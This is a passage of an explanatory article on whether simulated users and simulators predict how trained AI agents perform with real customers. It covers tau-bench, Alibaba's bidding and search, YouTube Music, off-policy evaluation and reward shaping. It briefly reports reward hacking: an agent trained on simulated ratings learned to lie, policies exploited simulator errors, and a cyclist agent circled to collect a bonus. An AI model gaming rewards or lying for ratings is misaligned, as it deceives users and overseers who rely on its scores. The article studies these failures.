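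### Easier customers

In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked which order he meant, he wasn't sure. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person just repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

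Zhou, Sun and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate patterns in the counts. GPT-4o changed its request in 19.1 percent of its messages, and people did so in 8.4 percent of theirs. The program counted these changes in all messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake, so they are only indirect evidence of how customers react to errors.

The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a high of 77.8 percent. The researchers conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode", where it rarely has to deal with vague or impatient customers.

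Some of this difference may come from the role-playing. A real customer knows what she wants to return, but a participant has to read it off a screen and can get it wrong. In a similar experiment, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated customers. If many of the participants' mistakes came from playing a role, real customers are easier to serve than the participants were. Real customers could also be harder to serve, since they have their own money at stake and more reason to get angry. The Carnegie Mellon study doesn't show which is true. It also used GPT-5 to discard badly played conversations, and in a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher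 had accepted. If GPT-5 tends to reject eccentric customers, the remaining ones are less eccentric than the public.

Other researchers have found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards, which makes the exact success rates unreliable. The errors affect the comparison between people and models less, because both did the same tasks. When the Carnegie Mellon team repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking barely changed, though the human conversations were still with the original agent. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) finds a large gap outside customer service too, comparing 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks.

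Telling a model to behave more like a person can correct some habits and make others worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, and get frustrated after errors. Across 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11. But its share of unsure messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, when people's was 6, and it used even more dashes. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, though a better prompt might exist.

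### Ratings, rewards and satisfied customers

The researchers also had models fill in the survey. GPT-5.1, whose answers they examined closely, rated the agent much more human-like than people did, by an average of 1.11 points on a three-option scale ("no", "partially" and "yes"). It also gave higher ratings than people for willingness to use the agent again, by 0.83 points on a five-option scale, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

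τ-bench's own reward of 1 or 0 doesn't use ratings. In 70.6 percent of the conversations that earned 0, the participant said the agent had succeeded. In 33 percent of those that earned 1, the participant said it had failed or only partly succeeded, so at most 67 percent of the benchmark's successes were successes for the customer. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.168. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also distributed in nearly the same way whether the reward was 0 or 1.

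The reward could still be right, because it checks the final database, which the customer can't see. The shop's rules also require the agent to refuse some requests. When participants said the agent had refused because of a rule and had explained this clearly, it earned a reward of 1 in 81 percent of cases, presumably because refusing was usually correct. But the reward accepts only one final database, so an agent that solves the problem in another acceptable way earns 0.

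For training, the main problem is that the reward is incomplete. If an agent can handle a return with 3 questions or with 12 and the database ends up the same, both conversations earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor the shorter one. Adding the simulated customer's rating to the reward is an unreliable fix, because GPT-5.1 rated the experience highly even when people were unimpressed. In the failed-booking experiment, training on simulated ratings also taught the agent to lie. The Carnegie Mellon results come from a single agent that wasn't trained on this reward in the study, so they don't show how satisfaction would change as training raised the score.

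### Which customers the simulation resembles

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They ran 115 retail tasks from τ-bench five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 of these tasks, three for each number of times the agent had succeeded, from zero to five. Groups of about 40 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers for the same agent.

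These 18 tasks were set up so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers is 50 percent. Its success rate was 50.6 percent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulation overstated its success with the second group by about 11 points. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0 percent of conversations with the second group, compared with 25.2 percent with the first. Among participants aged 55 and over, it succeeded 52.1 percent of the time with the first group and 33.4 percent with the second, though the second included only 22 people of that age. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

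The researchers also conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent failed these tasks in all five runs with GPT-4o but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with American participants. Part of this gap is probably a selection effect like the optimizer's curse. An agent that can solve a task 30 percent of the time will still fail five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The agent probably failed some of these tasks by chance and would sometimes have solved them if it had tried again with GPT-4o. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups' tasks came from the same set of 18.

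### Comparison with recorded shoppers

Records of real customers avoid the problem of paid actors. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 shopping sessions from Amazon. A model had to predict a customer's next action from the text of the current page and everything she had done so far in the session. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched her actual action exactly, including the search words or the product clicked.

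The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, got 11.9 percent right. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 4.3 percent. Training it on other customers' sessions, with explanations that another language model wrote for each action, raised its score to 17.3 percent.

These figures make the models look worse than they are. If a shopper is equally likely to click on any of three products, even a perfect simulator will match her click only a third of the time. Scoring by exact matches can also favour a less realistic simulator. If 60 percent of shoppers choose one product and 40 percent another, a simulator that always picks the first is right 60 percent of the time, while one that picks in the true proportions is right only 52 percent. The models also couldn't see the product pictures that real customers saw.

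Real customers searched 2.8 times per session on average, rarely used filters, and left without buying in 86 percent of sessions. The untrained models usually kept their first search, filtered the results, and bought far more often than real customers did. After searching for "disney gift", one customer changed the search to "disney gift card", while Claude clicked on a gift card in the results. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models bought so often because they had learned to complete tasks, which in a shop means buying something. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn little about customers who leave without buying.

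The researchers consider the models unreliable for predicting the results of A/B tests, where small errors in behaviour can change the conclusion. *SimGym* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests on 20 online shops, using language-model shoppers with personas based on each shop's real traffic. The simulated shoppers' responses to website changes had a correlation of 0.64 with real outcomes. That is useful for screening ideas, but it leaves more than half the variation in real outcomes unexplained.

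### Do more capable models make better customers?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their index with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI's more capable models were more realistic customers, with index scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Other companies' models showed no reliable trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

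However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse mainly on information, clarification and reactions to errors. Its calibration error was slightly lower than the older model's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes but the same calibration error as people. So a model can write quite differently from a real customer and still give a good estimate of how often the agent will succeed.

In the Amazon data, larger models usually predicted customers' actions better. Llama 3.1 got 5.1 percent right with 8 billion parameters and 8.2 percent with 70 billion. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the version before it (9.3 against 11.7 percent). Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. The newer model may be easier to serve, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks during training.

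Most of these models are now old. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models against a real A/B test of two ways to rank products on a large Asian shopping platform. It ran the same comparison on simulated shoppers and divided the simulated difference in click rates by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
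|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no special training | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on real shopping sessions | 0.71 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.58 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.15 |

Capability clearly helped in one respect, since the GPT-6 models reproduced an effect that the untrained small model almost entirely failed to reproduce. Their results also favoured the right ranking policy, which would be enough for a simple choice between the two. But a shop that had to weigh extra clicks against a cost, such as lower margins on the products it shows first, could choose wrongly if it believed the gain was twice its real size. One pair of policies is also weak evidence for comparing simulators, especially when the best result comes from the researchers' own training method.

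Training on real customers helped small models in both shopping studies, but which people a model learns from seems to matter. The Carnegie Mellon test included four models that other teams had trained to imitate people, one using dialogue from literature. These models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below GPT-4o, and often failed to follow the instructions about which customer to play.

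## When do policies trained in simulation fail with real customers?

The direct way to test whether a simulator is good enough to train in is to try the trained policies on real customers. Measuring how closely simulated customers resemble real ones can't settle the question, because nobody knows in advance which differences will matter to the agent. The trials with couriers and drivers described earlier went well, but each compared a new policy with an existing one, so they don't show whether scores in the simulator distinguish good policies from bad ones. Alibaba has published a comparison that does show this.

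### Ten bidding policies at Alibaba

On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, advertisers let software bid on their behalf for chances to show an ad. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, treat this as a problem for one advertiser with a limited budget. The state is the remaining budget and time. The action is a multiplier *a*, so the advertiser bids *a* × *v* for a chance worth *v*. The reward is the total value of the chances the advertiser wins. Such policies normally train in a simulator that replays recorded auctions.

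The team scored ten policies in the simulator and in live A/B tests. The simulated score is the value a policy won divided by the most it could have won with every price available in advance.

| Simulated rank | Simulated score | Live result | Live rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9118 | −2.50% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8731 | +3.10% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8656 | −3.20% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8656 | +1.20% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8594 | +4.30% | 2 |
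| 6 | 0.8563 | +4.30% | 2 |
| 7 | 0.8535 | +4.40% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8434 | −1.50% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8428 | +3.60% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8111 | +3.80% | 4 |

The policy with the highest simulated score lost 2.50 percent in live tests and ranked ninth of the ten, while the best live policy had ranked seventh in simulation. The five policies with the highest simulated scores gained 0.6 percent on average in live tests, and the other five gained 2.9 percent. Choosing one of the ten at random would have gained 1.75 percent on average, a better result than choosing by simulated score.

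Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the disagreement. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If policy *i*'s two ranks differ by d_i, then for *n* policies

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

When tied policies share the average of their ranks, the squared differences add up to 241, so ρ is about 1 − 1446/990 = −0.46. (The exact formula for ties gives −0.47.)

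With only ten policies, though, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in six even if the two rankings were unrelated. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.85 to 0.25. The table is therefore hard to reconcile with a simulator that ranks these policies well, but it doesn't show that a high simulated score makes a policy worse. The live results also come without margins of error, and eight of the ten simulated scores lie between 0.84 and 0.88, where a small error can change the order. The top policy's simulated score was far enough ahead of the others that a small error would not change its rank. The selection argument predicts a disappointing live result like this one when a policy's lead comes partly from the simulator's errors.

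Mou and colleagues blame two faults in the simulator. One is a missing stage of the auction. About a million advertisers compete for each chance, too many to evaluate carefully within milliseconds, so the platform first makes a rough estimate of the value for each of them and lets about a hundred through. It then values the chance accurately for these and holds the final auction. To win, an advertiser has to pass both thresholds:

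$$a\,v_1 \ge p_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a\,v_2 \ge p_2,$$

where v₁ and v₂ are the rough and accurate values and p₁ and p₂ the prices at each stage. The rough stage produces too much data to simulate, so the simulator checks only the final price.

Suppose v₁ = 0.4, v₂ = 0.6, p₁ = 20 and p₂ = 24. The old policy used *a* = 60, bid 24 at the rough stage and 36 in the final auction, and won. A policy with *a* = 45 would bid 18 at the rough stage and drop out. The simulator skips that stage, compares a bid of 27 with the final price of 24, and counts a win, so it makes lower bidding look better than it is. The simulator is also inaccurate for higher values of *a*, because they would get the advertiser into final auctions that it never reached before and that are missing from the simulator's records.

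The other fault is that prices in the simulator don't respond to the agent's bids. Real prices depend on everyone's bids, and rival advertisers change theirs. If an agent finds that advertising is cheap at four in the morning, it can buy any amount in the simulator at the recorded price. On the real site, rivals running similar software would soon bid the price up.

The team also built a small artificial advertising system with both stages, then built a simulator of it from final-stage records. Policies trained directly in the artificial system earned more than policies trained in the simulator. This supports the diagnosis, but it doesn't show which of the two faults reduces earnings more.

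### Learning within a safe band

Mou and colleagues decided that improving the simulator would help little and trained on live auctions instead. To limit the risk, the agent starts from the policy already in use. For part of each bidding period, it samples bids at random within a distance ξ of the existing policy's choice, favouring those that the policy in training rates highly. It follows the existing policy the rest of the time. The team then trains a new policy on the resulting records, using a method that discourages actions the records don't support, and repeats the cycle.

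The width of the band comes from a bound on how much a small change in a bid can cost:

$$\xi \le \frac{\epsilon}{L\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T}.$$

Here ε is the loss the company will accept, L is the most that total future value can change per unit of *a*, ΔT is the number of time steps with random bids, and t₁ is the first of them. With no discounting (γ = 1), an acceptable loss of 500, L = 25 and 10 steps of random bids, the agent may move *a* by at most 500/(25 × 10) = 2. The guarantee may not hold if the value used for L is too low. The proof that such an L exists assumes, among other things, that the number of auctions won grows at most in proportion to the bid.

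The team allowed a loss of 5 percent. With 1,300 real advertisers, exploration lowered the value won by 1.83 percent, compared with 3.32 percent for random bidding that didn't favour promising bids. The researchers then collected data from 10,000 advertisers and tested four successive policies on 1,500. The policies won 3.20, 3.41, 3.57 and 3.75 percent more value than a policy trained in the simulator. The improvement from round to round is less certain than these figures suggest, because the table they come from also lists gains over the existing policy, and those are 3.21 percent for the first policy and under 1 percent for each of the other three.

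But the existing policy was trained in the simulator, and it was good enough to bid for real advertisers and to serve as the centre of the band. Live learning then improved on it by a few percent. The band also limits what live learning can discover, because the new records never contain bids far from the existing policy's.

### Changing only the simulated user

Alibaba's ten policies may have differed in many ways. In a more controlled experiment, Suh, Raj and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of the same small assistant, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, against different simulated users (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026).

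The role-playing simulator was a larger Qwen model given a description of what the user wanted and told to act like a person, including by being vague at first and making occasional mistakes. The fine-tuned simulator was the same model, trained further on the user's side of about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Each practice conversation had up to five exchanges. Two other language models then scored it, using the same scoring for every assistant. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with others in its group, made high-scoring replies more likely.

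Next, 283 paid participants each chose something to write, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and worked on it with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better reply.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
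| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" here means the assistant before this extra training. Practising with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people had no preference between it and the untrained assistant. This is a very clear case of overfitting to the simulator. The language models that did the scoring may have contributed, since they can reward things people don't care about. But they scored both trained assistants, so the scoring alone can't explain why only one improved with people.

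The team trained one assistant per simulator, so the intervals reflect differences between participants and conversations but not chance differences between training runs. Results with more simulators make chance an unlikely explanation. For these results, the team used WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, in which language models check each reply against a list of requirements. The margins of error are about 2.5 percentage points.

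| Simulated user in training | Win rate over untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing, invents every message | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real opening message and persona | 61.3% |
| The same with a newer model, 14 billion parameters | 60.0% |
| The same with a newer model, 32 billion parameters | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
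| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% |

All three assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators did better than all five trained with role-playing ones. WildBench may favour the first three somewhat, because its tasks come from the same collection as the conversations used to fine-tune their simulators, though the conversations are different.

Suh and colleagues assigned personas at random, each a short description of a user, such as an impatient one. They count personas among the changes that helped, but most of the gain in the table came from real opening messages. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with both beat the one trained with real opening messages alone only 51.0 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

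The test with people is also harder to interpret because the fine-tuned simulator began each conversation with a real user's message, while the role-playing simulator in that test invented its own. Part of the difference may come from these openings, but they don't explain all of it. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0 percent of the time against the one trained with a role-playing simulator that also had real openings.

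Larger models improved the fine-tuned simulator, mostly between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Among role-playing simulators, the assistant trained with the newer 32-billion-parameter model beat its 14-billion counterpart 53.3 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the researchers' report of no significant gain is slightly too strong. Still, a role-playing simulator with 32 billion parameters trained a weaker assistant than a fine-tuned one with 7 billion.

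The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-playing simulator, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suspect that success in those two depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which talking to a more realistic user doesn't teach.

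It isn't clear which result a company with a customer-service agent should expect. A refund has a correct outcome, like a coding problem, but the agent first has to get the order number from a customer who may not know it. The experiment covered only open conversation, and the fine-tuned simulator doesn't transfer easily to τ-bench. According to the researchers, it learned from general chats and struggles with the long instructions and lists of tools that τ-bench's simulated customers need. The Carnegie Mellon team saw a similar problem when it tried other fine-tuned models as τ-bench customers.

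### Estimating a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation, which the JD.com team used to test FeedRec on old records, might seem the obvious way to catch such failures before a live test. Its simplest form, importance weighting, needs no simulator and extends the inverse propensity weighting described earlier. If the old policy π₀ took action a_i in situation x_i and earned r_i, the estimated value of a new policy π is

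$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose a shop has been sending a coupon to a random tenth of its customers. Of the 100 customers who got one, 30 bought something, and of the 900 who got none, 180 bought something. The shop wants to estimate what share of customers would buy if it sent coupons to a random half of them. Each record with a coupon gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each record without one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The estimate is (30 × 5 + 180 × 0.556)/1,000 = 25 percent. This is right, since half the customers would buy at a rate of 30 percent and the other half at 20 percent.

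The method works well for a single decision with two options, but over several weeks the weights multiply. To evaluate a policy that sends everyone a coupon three weeks in a row, the shop can use only the one customer in a thousand who happened to get three coupons, and each of these customers counts a thousand times. If one of them bought a sofa, that single purchase will make the policy look very effective.

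The estimate soon becomes unreliable even for the policy that sends coupons to half the customers each week. A common measure of reliability is the effective sample size, the number of records divided by the average squared weight. The average squared weight is 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.9 = 2.78 for one week and 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000, for ten. Ten weeks of records from a million customers are then about as informative as records from 37 customers under the new policy.

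A large catalogue causes the same trouble in a single step. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) gives an example based on advertising. A system chooses among a million and one advertisements in a thousand kinds of situation. It shows the one it ranks highest 99 percent of the time and picks at random among the others the other 1 percent. Even with a billion records, each situation has only 10,000 random showings to spread over a million advertisements. If one of these gets a click on its only showing, importance weighting estimates its click rate at 10,000 percent. An engineer can cap the weights to rule out impossible figures, but then whether one lucky click beats the existing system depends on the cap.

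Importance weighting can also give unreliable estimates on real data. *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) evaluated agents for a shop inside a game by the Chinese company NetEase. The shop offers each player nine items in three rows, and a row unlocks only when the previous one has sold out. Plain importance weighting estimated one agent's reward at 131 times the old policy's and four others' at about nine times. When the weight of each step was limited to between 0.1 and 10, almost every record hit a limit, and the estimate for four of the five agents was exactly 1.00 times the old policy's reward.

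Doubly robust estimation is more stable. It begins with a model's prediction of the reward, r̂, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

For single decisions, the estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. At NetEase, it produced plausible figures, between 0.77 and 2.20 times the old policy's reward, but its ranking of the agents was doubtful. It put an agent trained with the A2C algorithm 23 percent below the old policy and one trained with DQN 43 percent above it, yet in a later live test the A2C agent outsold both the DQN agent and the old system. The comparison is loose because the estimates were for single pages and the live test covered whole visits.

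Alibaba couldn't have relied on off-policy evaluation either. According to Mou and colleagues, the standard method in automatic bidding is to run the new policy in the simulator, which is how the team got the misleading scores.

### Testing in a different simulator

Wang and colleagues recommend that, before a live test, a team compare the simulator's predictions with real records, run the policy in the simulator, apply off-policy evaluation, and run the policy in another simulator built from test data, preferably from a later period. Holding back some customers for testing, as many researchers do instead, offers little protection if the same simulator supplies those customers' reactions.

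NetEase's results show why it isn't enough for a simulator to predict purchases accurately. The simulator ranked an item that a player bought above one the player didn't buy about 96 percent of the time, but its prediction of the total reward from a visit was off by 66 on average, when a visit was worth about 165. Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict a single visit exactly. But on records from after the company switched to reinforcement learning, the average error was 65 for a simulator trained on those records and 81 for one trained only on earlier records.

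In preliminary runs, the team also varied which records it used to build the simulator and train three agents that learn from fixed data. The best agent's predicted score ranged from 197 to 289 per visit depending on the records, but the same method came first every time.

In a month-long live test, players saw items chosen by one of four systems. Agents trained in the simulator with PPO, A2C and DQN sold 23.9, 19.0 and 14.3 percent more by value than the previous system, which recommended what each player seemed most interested in. All four had ranked in the same order in simulation, a match that would happen by chance only one time in 24. But the differences were larger in simulation, where PPO earned 41 percent more than DQN, compared with 8 percent more with real players. Policies trained in Virtual Taobao also succeeded with real shoppers, so Alibaba's bidding result isn't typical of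 every commercial simulator.

The Berkeley team tested its assistants with unfamiliar simulated users, including one it had fine-tuned on later conversations with different chatbots. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening and persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
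| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the basic role-playing simulator, so a company that tested only with that simulator would have had no reason to prefer either. The other rows favour the assistant that people also preferred. That assistant has an advantage with the fine-tuned test users because they resemble the ones it trained with, but it also did better with role-playing users it had not trained with.

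In the Berkeley team's tests with the fine-tuned user, a similar gap grew as conversations got longer. The atypical replies apparently led the weaker assistant into situations it hadn't encountered in training, much as errors compound in the simulation lemma. A test of one or two turns could miss most of the gap.

These tests would have given only a partial warning, though. They show that training with the role-playing simulator was the worse choice, but they also suggest that it improved the assistant by about 12 points, whereas the participants noticed no improvement. Such tests also can't reveal an error that all the simulators share, such as fixed prices in an auction.

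### The case for simulated tests

Despite these problems, Aouali and colleagues recommend using simulators to evaluate policies because they think the alternatives are worse. Researchers often score a recommender by hiding some of the items a person chose and checking whether it predicts them. These scores correlate poorly with the results of live tests, partly because they measure what people choose on their own, while a company wants to know how its recommendations will change those choices. Importance weighting does estimate the effect of recommendations, but it fails when there are millions of possible ones. A simulator can at least calculate the reward for any policy, including one that nobody has tried.

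The paper distinguishes two uses of simulated customers. In the first, a team creates many artificial populations, trains a learning method on each, and checks whether the method learns what it should. If it does, the team trains the same method on real records. The artificial customers needn't be accurate for this, just as a programmer can test a sorting program on made-up lists. The second, more ambitious use is to fit one simulator to past records as closely as possible, find the best policy in it, and deploy that policy directly. Alibaba's bidding simulator was an example of the second use, and the ten policies are a good reason to stop at the first.

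One objection is that a simulator good enough to replace live tests would need to model users as well as the recommender does. Aouali and colleagues accept this objection for the ambitious use of simulators, where someone has to decide when the simulator is accurate enough. They call that use probably too idealistic and their whole proposal speculative, and they keep A/B tests as the final evaluation. Two of them had helped build RecoGym, one of the simulators they recommend.

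### New listeners at YouTube Music

Google has since tried something close to the ambitious version. When people first open YouTube Music, they see a scrolling list of artists and tap the ones they like, and the list changes in response. Each person does this only once, so someone who gets a bad experimental version can't be given a better one later. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov et al., 2024) describes a simulator for testing new ways of choosing the artists.

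One neural network generates a synthetic listener's real tastes. It learned from earlier users, whose favourites Google inferred from what they played in the weeks after signing up. Another network predicts whether the listener will select or skip each artist and when she will stop. The simulated listeners then use test accounts on the production system, so the simulation includes all the software that chooses what they see.

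The team used the simulator to predict the effect of a new policy that favours artists people are likely to select. The networks had learned only from the previous policy's records. The table gives percentage changes from the previous policy, with 95 percent intervals.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | 134,000 | −0.76 (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25 (−3.57 to 1.07) |
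| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36 (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17 (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78 (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation's results were close to what happened after launch on both measures. The live test's intervals were too wide to show whether the simulation agreed with it. The simulation's intervals were narrower, which Hsu and colleagues regard as an advantage, but they measure only sampling error, not the sim-to-real gap. The simulation's credibility therefore depends on the figures after launch, and on the assumption that users' habits didn't change for other reasons in the meantime.

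The researchers next used the simulator to choose a setting that balances popular artists against variety. They simulated nine values and tried three of them live. The three ranked in the same order in the combined live data as in simulation, with the best simulated value first. But when they split the live data into three shorter periods, each period gave a different order, and only one matched the combined data.

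This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three policies would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the top two differed by only 0.04 percentage points live, with margins of error above one point. The winning value gained 2.35 percent in simulation and 0.79 percent live. The optimizer's curse would explain such a drop for the best of nine values, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

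Hsu and colleagues say that such a simulator can be informative if it has learned from varied behaviour and the new policy isn't radically different from the old ones. YouTube Music's case was favourable in other ways too. One listener's choices don't raise prices for everyone else, as bids do on Taobao. The team was also choosing among a few settings for existing methods, which leaves far less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors than reinforcement learning over thousands of rounds with the same synthetic listeners.

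## Can the reward be designed so that simulator errors do not pay?

A company that can't find its simulator's errors may still be able to keep the agent from gaining reward by exploiting them. Alibaba tried this with Taobao's search engine. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator in which a customer types a request, sees a page of products, and then buys, turns to the next page or leaves. The agent chooses a list of numbers that determines the order of the products, and it receives a reward of 1 for a purchase.

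The team ran a random policy on part of the real traffic and collected about 400 million records. They then trained a generator to produce customers and requests that a discriminator couldn't tell from real ones. The standard version of this method kept producing the most common kinds of customer, so the team added one term that rewarded variety and another that kept the mix of customer types close to the real one. To simulate reactions, they trained an artificial customer and an artificial search engine together, and rewarded interactions that another network couldn't tell from the records. The artificial customer trained with a search engine that kept changing, which should help it respond sensibly to new policies.

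Some policies still did well in Virtual Taobao and poorly on the real site. The simulator was more accurate for policies that resembled the historical one, but, as Shi and colleagues put it, "similar policy means little improvement". Their compromise was to penalise unusually large actions. If ‖a‖ is the length of the action vector, the new reward is

$$r' = \frac{r}{1+\rho\,\max\{\|a\|-\mu,\,0\}}.$$

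The team set μ = 0.01, because most recorded actions were small, and ρ = 1. An action of length 0.51 then has its reward divided by 1.5, so a purchase earns 0.67 instead of 1. If small actions lead to a purchase on 10 percent of simulated pages, this larger action has to reach more than 15 percent before training favors it. A simulator error that inflates its purchase rate from 10 to 14 percent is no longer enough, but one that inflates it to 16 percent still is. The penalty also depends only on an action's length, so it doesn't catch odd combinations of small numbers.

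In live tests, an agent trained with the penalty sold more items, and a higher total value, than an agent trained without it. The researchers also compared the penalised agent with two supervised methods. One copied the recorded actions that had led to purchases, and the other also avoided actions that hadn't. Customers bought something on 10.1 percent of the agent's pages, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for the supervised methods. Shi and colleagues give no margins of error and report no comparison with Taobao's usual search engine.

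They also tested how well a policy would hold up as customers changed. They trained it in a simulator built from one day's records and ran it in simulators built from records a day, a week and a month later. It held up better than a policy trained in a simpler simulator, which did worse than random sorting in the one-month test. But they ran these tests only in simulators, so the results don't show how long either policy would have lasted with real customers.

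### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add to a reward instead of reducing it. Purchases are rare, so a shop might add $0.50 to its agent's reward whenever a customer opens a message. If a customer gets one message a week and opens half of them, the bonus averages $0.25 a week. But the messages annoy her and reduce the shop's profit by $0.20 a week. With γ = 0.9, a weekly amount that continues forever is worth ten times as much. The agent never stops sending messages, because it gains $2.50 in bonuses and loses only $2.00 in profit.

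Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let Φ be $0.50 if the customer opened the latest message and zero otherwise. When she opens one after ignoring the last, the agent gains 0.9 × 0.50 = $0.45. If she ignores the next, it loses $0.50, and a week's discounting makes that $0.45 too. Over any sequence of states, the terms cancel in the same way:

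$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent still gets early feedback when a customer opens a message, but it now loses $2.00 by writing every week. If episodes end after ten weeks, the designer also has to set the final potential to zero. Otherwise the agent keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 0.50, or about $0.17, for getting the customer to open the last message.

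Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen's lecture slides on the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away.

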